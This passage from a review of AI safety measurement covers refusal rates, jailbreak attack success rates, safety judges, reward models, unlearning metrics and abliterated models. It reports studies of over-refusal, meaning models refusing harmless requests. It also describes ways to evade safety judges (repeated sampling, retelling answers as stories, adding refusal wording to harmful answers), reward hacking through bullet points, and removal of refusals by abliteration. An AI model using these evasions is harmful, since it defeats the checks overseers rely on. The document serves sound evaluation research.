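| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 0.81 | 91% / 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 0.79 | 93% / 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 0.37 | 91% / 63% | 0.28 |

A model could refuse 99% of encoded harmful requests because it recognises the harm through the encoding or because it refuses anything encoded. Llama's responses to the harmless requests show that it was refusing anything encoded. On the encoded harmful requests alone, Llama looks like the safest of the four models, and Mistral looks as safe as Qwen, although Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text.

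The encoded requests came with a sentence announcing that they were encoded. When Zhang and colleagues put that sentence in front of plain-text requests, Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones and Qwen refused 12%. So Llama refused mostly because of the announcement, and Qwen mostly because of the encoding.

They also tested Tülu at different stages of its published safety training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, and J rose from 0.20 to 0.46. A tester who used only the harmful requests would have seen no improvement, and perhaps a slight decline.

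The judge counted replies that merely repeated the encoded text as refusals, which could have inflated the rates, but excluding them hardly changed J for this encoding. The size of the effect does vary by encoding; with another one, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones (J = 0.18). Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all encoded text. Someone who thinks it should might be happy with Llama's behaviour, but would still need the results on harmless requests to tell whether Llama was refusing encoded text in general or only harmful requests.

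This control is easy to run, and researchers have long known about it. But Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks of this kind and found that only one reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests that had been transformed.

### Neither refusing nor helping

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt doesn't necessarily help with it, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% may not give the attack success rate (ASR). Lee, Sriram and Erichson measured both rates on 50 harmful chemistry requests in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026). They tested four OpenAI models alone and inside several science agents, which are systems that give a model tools and instructions for research. The table shows the results for one agent, DrugAgent, on requests without any attack.

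| Model | Alone: refusal rate | Alone: ASR | In DrugAgent: refusal rate | In DrugAgent: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

When the first three models run alone, their refusal rate and ASR add up to between 95% and 100%, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have estimated ASR well. For GPT-6-Luna, the two rates add up to less than 50% alone and only 10% inside DrugAgent. Of the four models in DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna has both the lowest refusal rate and the lowest ASR. Judged by refusal rate, putting it in the agent made it much less safe, but its ASR did not clearly change.

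The results don't show what the other 90% of its responses were. A keyword search detected the refusals and could have missed some with unusual wording, and models judged the attacks, with errors of their own. In some responses, the model may have tried to help but got the chemistry wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that such safety would be fragile, because a more capable model would make fewer mistakes. They included no harmless requests, so their data can't show whether any of these systems distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

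### When low violation rates are genuine

A good safety score can result from blanket refusal, but doesn't always. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They paired each with a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. Violation rates, the share of harmful instructions a model responded to unethically, ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

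Low violation rates in this test didn't come from blanket refusal. Only one model refused more than half of the harmless instructions, and the average refusal rate on them was 11.9%. If the safest models had been refusing everything, low violation rates would also have gone with high rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless instructions), but the rank correlation between the two rates was only −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

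There was still a trade-off between safety and helpfulness within families of models. The correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of harmless instructions. Comparing models across developers can hide this trade-off, because some developers' models are both safer and more helpful than others'. Seven models is a small sample, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a developer's next, safer version will be equally helpful.

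The study also includes a real model that resembles the invented one that refuses the wrong prompts. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts for the 17 worst models, medgemma-4b-it went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. Yet all 17 models still had violation rates of at least 71.9% with the reminder. Since medgemma-4b-it refused nearly every harmless instruction and still responded unethically to most harmful ones, its overall refusal rate would have been a poor guide to its safety.

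*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models (a correlation of −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. These examples are better evidence than the correlation, because harmful compliance was measured too noisily to correlate strongly with anything. Two judge models agreed much less about it (a correlation of 0.36) than about over-refusal (0.99). Over-refusal also depends on the test, as Airavata refused only 1.6% of another set of harmless prompts.

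Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal rates are a poor proxy for safety. Their correlation supports this for refusals of harmless prompts. The conclusion does not extend to refusals of harmful prompts, because each clear refusal leaves the model one less chance to do harm.

### When a refusal rate is useful

J cannot exceed the refusal rate on harmful prompts, so a low rate means a low J. Mistral Large 3 refused one of 75 attempts at the 15 blatantly dangerous prompts in RefusalBench, so its J on them could be at most about 0.013, regardless of how it treated harmless prompts. A high rate does not guarantee a high J, because the model may also refuse many harmless prompts.

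A tester who already knows that a group of models rarely refuses harmless prompts can use the refusal rate on harmful ones as a close approximation of J. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so ranking those models by refusals of harmful prompts would give almost the same order as J. Using refusals of harmful prompts alone would overrate the most cautious Claude models, which refused between 10% and 24% of the harmless prompts. A regulator who cares only about misuse might accept that error.

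Customers may need to know the refusal rate itself. In an automated research pipeline with many steps, a single refusal can stop the whole run. If a model refuses 5% of legitimate steps, independently of one another, a ten-step run will fail about 40% of the time.

Repeating the same prompts can also show that a service has changed. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, only weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro had become better at distinguishing hazardous prompts from harmless ones, and GPT-5.5 had become worse.

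## Reanalysis of attack success rates

If a judge marks one attack as successful on 65% of goals and another on 40%, those attack success rates (ASRs) describe what happened in one experiment. People usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as that one attack is stronger or, when the rates come from two models, that one model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues reran and reanalysed several published comparisons and found that the rates often don't support such conclusions.

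Comparing attack success rates means comparing their estimands, the success probabilities that the rates are supposed to estimate. To define an estimand, a tester has to specify a threat model, which consists of the criteria for success, the distribution of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands would be worth comparing even if someone knew them exactly. A comparison that gives one attack more tries than another fails this condition, even with a perfect judge. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its estimand. A bad judge makes the measurements invalid even if the attacks get equal tries.

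### How many tries each goal gets

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed, and many studies treat a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival attack. Their attack collected 392 answers per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack got only one answer per goal. The extra tries could explain all or only part of the difference, and we can't tell which from the two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to judge 392 of the 500 variants that the rival attack produced as it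 ran.

Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) on one attempt can also have very different rates after many attempts, depending on how their failures are spread over prompts. For example, one model might always fail on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails a fifth of the time on every prompt. Both have a one-attempt ASR of 0.2. But on best-of-49, which counts a prompt if any of 49 attack attempts succeeds, the first model's ASR is still 0.2 and the second's is almost 1.

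Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real model. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful prompts, 49 times each, at each of the 49 settings that Huang and colleagues had used for choosing the next word. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly more than zero, which is enough to matter over 49 tries. For a single try at this model, the results mostly contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some settings make models more vulnerable, although the one-try rate did rise more clearly in the smaller 7B version.

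Any elaborate attack should therefore do better than simply repeating the unaltered prompt. Chu and colleagues studied 17 attacks, giving each about 50 tries per goal, but they tried the unaltered prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got an attack success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, and many had scored below 0.6.

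The 0.83 is probably too high, because the judge also had 50 chances per prompt to mistake a failure for a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 other unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each, at a less random setting. The classifier released by Huang and colleagues, which was also the judge in the rerun, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions counted 50%, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, counted about 42%. Even so, repetition alone raised the success rate from 0% with one try per request to 50%, as scored by that language model.

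Rankings of attacks can also depend on the number of tries. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They explain such reversals by how success probabilities vary between goals. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), then for large numbers of tries n and N,

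share of goals unmet after N tries ≈ share unmet after n tries × (n / N)^α

The parameter α is small when many goals have a success probability close to zero. If two attacks both leave 40% of goals unmet after 100 tries, the share unmet after 1,000 tries is about 13% for the one with α = 0.5 and about 32% for the one with α = 0.1. With 100 tries per goal, this method predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The predicted ASR is based on the judge's scoring, so it includes any false positives that accumulate over 1,000 tries.

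The name of a metric doesn't always show how a study combined its attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean the share of goals achieved by at least one variant of an attack, or the success rate of the single best variant. If two variants each succeed on a different half of the goals, the attack success rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that in two families of attacks, the best single variant failed on prompts where other variants succeeded. A defender who fixed only the prompts on which the best variant succeeded would remain vulnerable on the others.

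### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Let a be the true success rate. Here a successful attack is a positive, so the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Successes make up a fraction a of the answers and failures make up 1 − a, so with one try per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

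Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When half the attacks succeed, a judge with an accuracy of 0.80 has a TPR 0.6 higher than its FPR. The expected ASR is half the sum of the two rates, so it could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. If a paper reports only its judge's overall accuracy, readers cannot tell whether a 14-point gap in ASR is real.

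Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of models in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which one attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The same study reported that both kinds of judge often misclassified a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

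A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates on every system preserves the systems' order on average but shrinks the gaps between them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's Youden's J (its TPR minus its FPR). They recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges the same way. In one of their examples, where 8.3% of answers broke the rules, a judge with a J of 0.61 had an accuracy of 0.85, while a judge with a J of 0.49 had an accuracy of 0.90. Choosing by accuracy would select the second judge, which shrinks gaps more but also raises fewer false alarms, so its results are less noisy. By the figures they give, the two judges would need almost the same number of answers to detect a small difference between models, so J alone is not enough to choose a judge when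 violations are rare.

False positives matter most for very safe models. If a judge has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.12, which are similar to the rates of real judges, the expected ASR is 12% for a model on which attacks never succeed and about 13% for one on which they succeed 2% of the time. A tester would need thousands of answers to tell these models apart.

### Tests of safety judges

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, matched the labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. On the second set, which left out refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark matched 85.5% of the labels, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Its TPR and FPR on that set work out to 0.75 and 0.12. It would still have reported an ASR of 26%, close to the true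 22%, because its missed successes partly offset its false alarms. On a much safer model, there would be few successes to detect or miss, so most of the reported successes would be false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much harsher on automatic judges, reporting that four of them did barely better than chance on balanced samples from 6,642 answers that models had given under attack and people had labelled. One judge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, so moving its threshold would not have helped much. However, another automatic judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful. This selection removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the results show that judges are bad at checking one another's decisions on difficult cases, but not that they are close to chance on everything a model writes.

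The difficult cases still matter, because an attack that makes thousands of attempts needs only one false alarm per goal to score 100%. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This adjustment removes false alarms but can't restore successes that the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the unflagged answers. Taking a vote among judges isn't a reliable fix either, because on some of the requested behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

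A judge's error rates can also depend on the style of an answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell each one as a story. A human annotator confirmed that the retelling left the harmfulness labels unchanged, so a perfect judge would flag 50% of the answers in each version.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original / story | All answers flagged: original / story |
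|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% / 36% | 55% / 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 70% | 30% / 17% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% / 2% | 54% / 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 55% / 47% |

A model that tends to answer in stories would look 16 points safer than an equally harmful model that doesn't if HarmBench's classifier were the judge, but slightly more dangerous if LLaMA Guard 3 were. Deliberate edits to the answers had larger effects. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, but after one kind of edit, which left the harmful content in place, it missed all 50 harmful answers, so any model whose answers had that form would get an ASR of zero.

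Refusal wording can also mislead judges. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine safety classifiers and found that adding refusal wording to a harmful answer could change the verdict to harmless. On one test set, refusal wording at the start of the answer changed WildGuard's verdict on 38% of harmful answers, while neutral sentences did so on less than 1%. WildGuard's highest figure across two test sets and three positions in the answer was 59%. A likely explanation is that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training set were labelled harmless, so the set had no examples of answers that refuse in words and then help anyway. On the test that gave the 38% figure, two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers changed only about 5% of their verdicts, hardly more than with neutral sentences. How much this distorts published ASRs depends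 on how often models refuse and help in the same answer, which the study did not measure.

The crudest judges count any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues got an ASR of 96.0% with such a judge and 2.7% with the language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. That family ranked first of eight by one judge and last by the other. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only restated the request in English, so, as with refusal rates, an answer that doesn't refuse may still not help. The language model was not always the stricter judge, however. On a different attack, it found successes on 37% of goals, while the classifier from Huang and colleagues found none.

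### Harmful prompts that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) is misleading if the goals aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, the ASR for these prompts ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models, and in some categories it was 0.8 or more. One prompt was a question about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering it.

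Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked only whether the model could do something, without the details it would need to do it. A model that followed the policy perfectly could therefore have an ASR of anywhere from 20% to 90% on these prompts, depending on how many of the borderline ones it complied with. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition.

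This audit covers only one category of one dataset, so it doesn't show how common such prompts are elsewhere, but it casts doubt on comparisons between categories. A higher ASR for political activities than for crime might mean that a model is worse at handling politics, or that the political prompts were milder. The comparison would make more sense if both sets were samples of what users actually ask.

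*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) audited 1,050 exchanges and found that labels on prompts agreed with labels on whole exchanges only 57% to 63% of the time. Most of the disagreements were safe answers to malicious prompts, which a safe model should produce, so the low agreement is weak evidence against the prompts. The paper gives better evidence that the choice of prompts affects comparisons between models. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven.

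### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the expected ASR can be solved for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample and then applying this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the example of the equally vulnerable systems, the correction gives the true rate for both. For system A, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.5, and for system B, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.5.

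The correction can make the comparison less accurate if the tester uses one set of error rates for both systems. Averaging the judge's rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, and the corrected success rates become 0.38 and 0.62. The systems are equally vulnerable, but the correction has widened the false gap between them from 14 points to 23. Dividing by the judge's J magnifies any remaining error, and more so as J falls. With a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

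Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this among models answering biology questions. Two judges had J values of 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. Using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. A more stable method starts from human labels on a sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise. It requires more labelling, but a tester needs labels for each model anyway to check whether sharing error rates is safe.

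These corrections apply to single answers. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among answers.

### Comparisons that hold up

A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible, once someone has read the answer and confirmed that it is harmful. This holds regardless of how many tries the attack took, how representative the prompt was or how often the judge is wrong about other answers. Much red teaming (the deliberate search for a model's failures) aims only to find such examples, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. A developer who wants to fix a weakness may not need an attack success rate.

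Attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable when they are measured under one fixed threat model, with the same goals, success criteria, number of tries and access, and the tester has corrected them using judge error rates measured separately for each system. The systems' own settings can differ if users will get those settings. A large gap can show a real difference even when the exact error rates are unknown. Suppose human labels show that, for each of two systems, the judge recognises at least 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags at most 10% of failed ones. If the measured one-try ASRs are 60% and 20%, the first system's true rate must be at least 56% and the second's at most 25%, apart from sampling noise. If the measured rates are 46% and 40%, the judge's errors could explain the entire difference.

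## Experiments on models known to differ

When two models' attack success rates differ, testers usually have no independent way to find out which model is safer. In a known-groups test, researchers start with models they already know to differ in some property and check whether a statistic separates them. Sometimes they created the difference themselves, for instance by teaching a set of facts to only one model. In other cases they find out later, by using the models and seeing which does better.

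An early example is Alexander D'Amour and colleagues' 2020 study of what they called underspecification. They trained groups of models that differed only in details such as their random starting values. The models in a group scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, such as medical images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The held-out score therefore could not be used to predict which models would work well with a new camera.

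### Reward models with the same accuracy

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, called the policy, during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, but they can also train a policy with it and examine the result.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three standard benchmarks were nearly equal, at 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% for RRM-32B. Each then provided the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation,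 but the average performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

Lai and colleagues blame choices that are right for the wrong reasons. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could earn more reward by adding bullet points than by being kind. Depending on the benchmark, 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had the wrong reasons, compared with 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reasons are also right, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' performance, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

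These correlations come from seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast. Recalculating them from the published scores of the other six gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was a fairly good guide among those six, all versions of Qwen3, but failed badly for RRM-32B. The stricter score also partly measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them.

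### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each possible answer. Leaving aside any penalty for straying from the original model, training changes the parameter for answer y at a rate proportional to

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

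Here π(y) is the probability of the answer y, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, the policy barely changes, because r(y) − r̄ is tiny for the likely answers and π(y) is tiny for the unlikely ones.

| Answer | Current probability | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | nearly 50% | 1 | 1 |
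| Poor | nearly 50% | 0.999 | −1 |
| Terrible | nearly 0% | −1 | 0 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 gets one wrong, ranking the terrible answer above the poor one. But the rate for the good answer is about 0.00025 with reward model 1 and 0.5 with reward model 2, which is 2,000 times faster. Both models' scores already span −1 to 1, so rescaling them to a common range would not help. In the accurate model, an answer the policy almost never gives accounts for nearly all of that range.

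Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the initial policy's own answers. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound also applies to the true reward, the one the developer actually cares about. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, as long as it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. The second theorem assumes a separate parameter for each answer, as in the example, and both assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

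The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with six reward models, using another, high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five of the six in the usual way, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own answers. They made the sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

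| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones.

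The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary reward models, ranking by accuracy on the policy's own answers gives the same order as ranking by variance, and only the artificial sixth model breaks the pattern. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. The last column, which measures accuracy on other models' answers, is more worrying for anyone who relies on published benchmarks, because those also use answers from other models. Among the ordinary reward models, the least accurate on those answers had the highest variance and the most accurate had the lowest. Accuracy matters more in longer training runs, where the policy has time to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes and the true reward can start to fall.

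### Selecting answers and training on them

Accuracy is a better guide when a reward model is only used to select answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven test sets. The models' accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they did at this. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a policy with an average score of 54.1. Benchmark scores roughly identified the worst reward models, but decent ones, scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, all brought the policy to about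 the same level, close to the 60.3 that a simpler training method had reached.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when used to train a policy, because they were built from a different model than the policy was. This may also have contributed to RRM-32B's failure, since the policy and the other six reward models in that comparison were all built from Qwen3. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still look good in their results.

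Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each so that the models would differ. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. A substitute's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how much of the possible improvement it delivered in best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 in reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore informative about training, but it is too coarse to choose between two reward models with similar scores, which could still give quite different results. Wen and colleagues found that comparing more answers per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same labelling budget.

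### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. Developers need a metric that shows whether the knowledge is gone. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 such metrics on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Thirty had learned facts about a set of invented authors, in formats ranging from biographies to questions and answers. The other 30 had trained on similar material without those facts, and could not have picked them up elsewhere because the authors don't exist.

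All 12 metrics partly separated the two groups, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.95. The best was the truth ratio (0.95), which compares the probability of the correct answer with those of incorrect alternatives. Extraction strength, which reflects how little of a memorised answer a model must be given to complete the rest, scored 0.92. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, scored only 0.79, probably because a model can match much of an answer's wording without having learned the fact in it. The worst was the probability of a paraphrased answer (0.71). With 30 models in each group, the standard errors are roughly 0.03 to 0.07, so the order of the best few metrics is uncertain.

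In *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026), Chen, He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 13 metrics for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text. Seven of the metrics appear in both studies. Four of those seven (LOSS, Min-K%, ZLIB and Min-K%++) are membership tests, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether the model was trained on a given text.

| Metric | AUROC, text only | AUROC, images and text |
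|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| ZLIB | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Answer probability and ROUGE are among the worst of the seven metrics on text but the best two on images and text, so the ranking does not carry over. A metric that passes a known-groups test on one kind of model may therefore need testing again on another.

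Two of the other metrics in the second study, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions (0.63) and on classification questions (0.60), did little better than guessing, though they seem like obvious ways to test knowledge. The best metric, at 0.99, was a statistical test that compares a model's truth ratios with those of a reference model trained without the facts. Developers of large models rarely have such a reference, because the main reason to use unlearning is to avoid the expense of retraining.

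Both studies also checked whether a metric's result holds when the model is changed, such as by storing its weights at lower precision. The fill-in-the-blank and classification metrics had combined scores of 0.99 and 0.95 out of 1 on this test. But a metric that hardly responds to anything will also be stable. Dorna and colleagues combine robustness with the known-groups result because a metric with a constant value would be perfectly robust.

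It is also easier for a metric to separate models that learned the facts from models that never did than to assess an unlearned model, which is what developers need it for. An unlearned model once had the knowledge and may only be withholding it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, note that a model that refuses every question on the topic can get a ROUGE score near zero, whereas a model retrained without the data would often give partly correct answers. If a lower score counts as better, the model that refuses ranks above the retrained model, which never learned the facts.

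Dorna and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by reteaching the facts to models that counted as unlearned according to a metric, and teaching them to a model that had never seen them. If the knowledge were gone, both should learn at about the same speed. ROUGE scored 0.48 out of 1 on this check, which means the models it counted as unlearned learned the facts roughly twice as fast as the model that had never seen them. Extraction strength scored 0.68 and had the best overall result of the 12 metrics.

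### Safe models and their abliterated copies

Abliterating a model means removing its refusal behaviour, usually by deleting a pattern in its activations, while keeping most of its abilities. A model and its abliterated copy are therefore a convenient pair for testing a safety score. *When No Benchmark Exists* used such pairs in May 2026 to test SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models in languages and sectors that have no labelled safety benchmark.

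In SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100. The experiment covered three sizes of Qwen3.5 and an abliterated copy of each, with ten runs per model on eight Norwegian scenarios. Across 12 combinations of model size, auditor and judge, the AUROC for separating safe models from abliterated ones was between 0.89 and 1.00.

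Each of these AUROCs compares ten runs of a model with ten runs of its copy. They show that the gap between the two is large relative to the variation between runs. The test used only three pairs of models, all from one family, so it doesn't show that SimpleAudit would separate safe models from unsafe ones in general.

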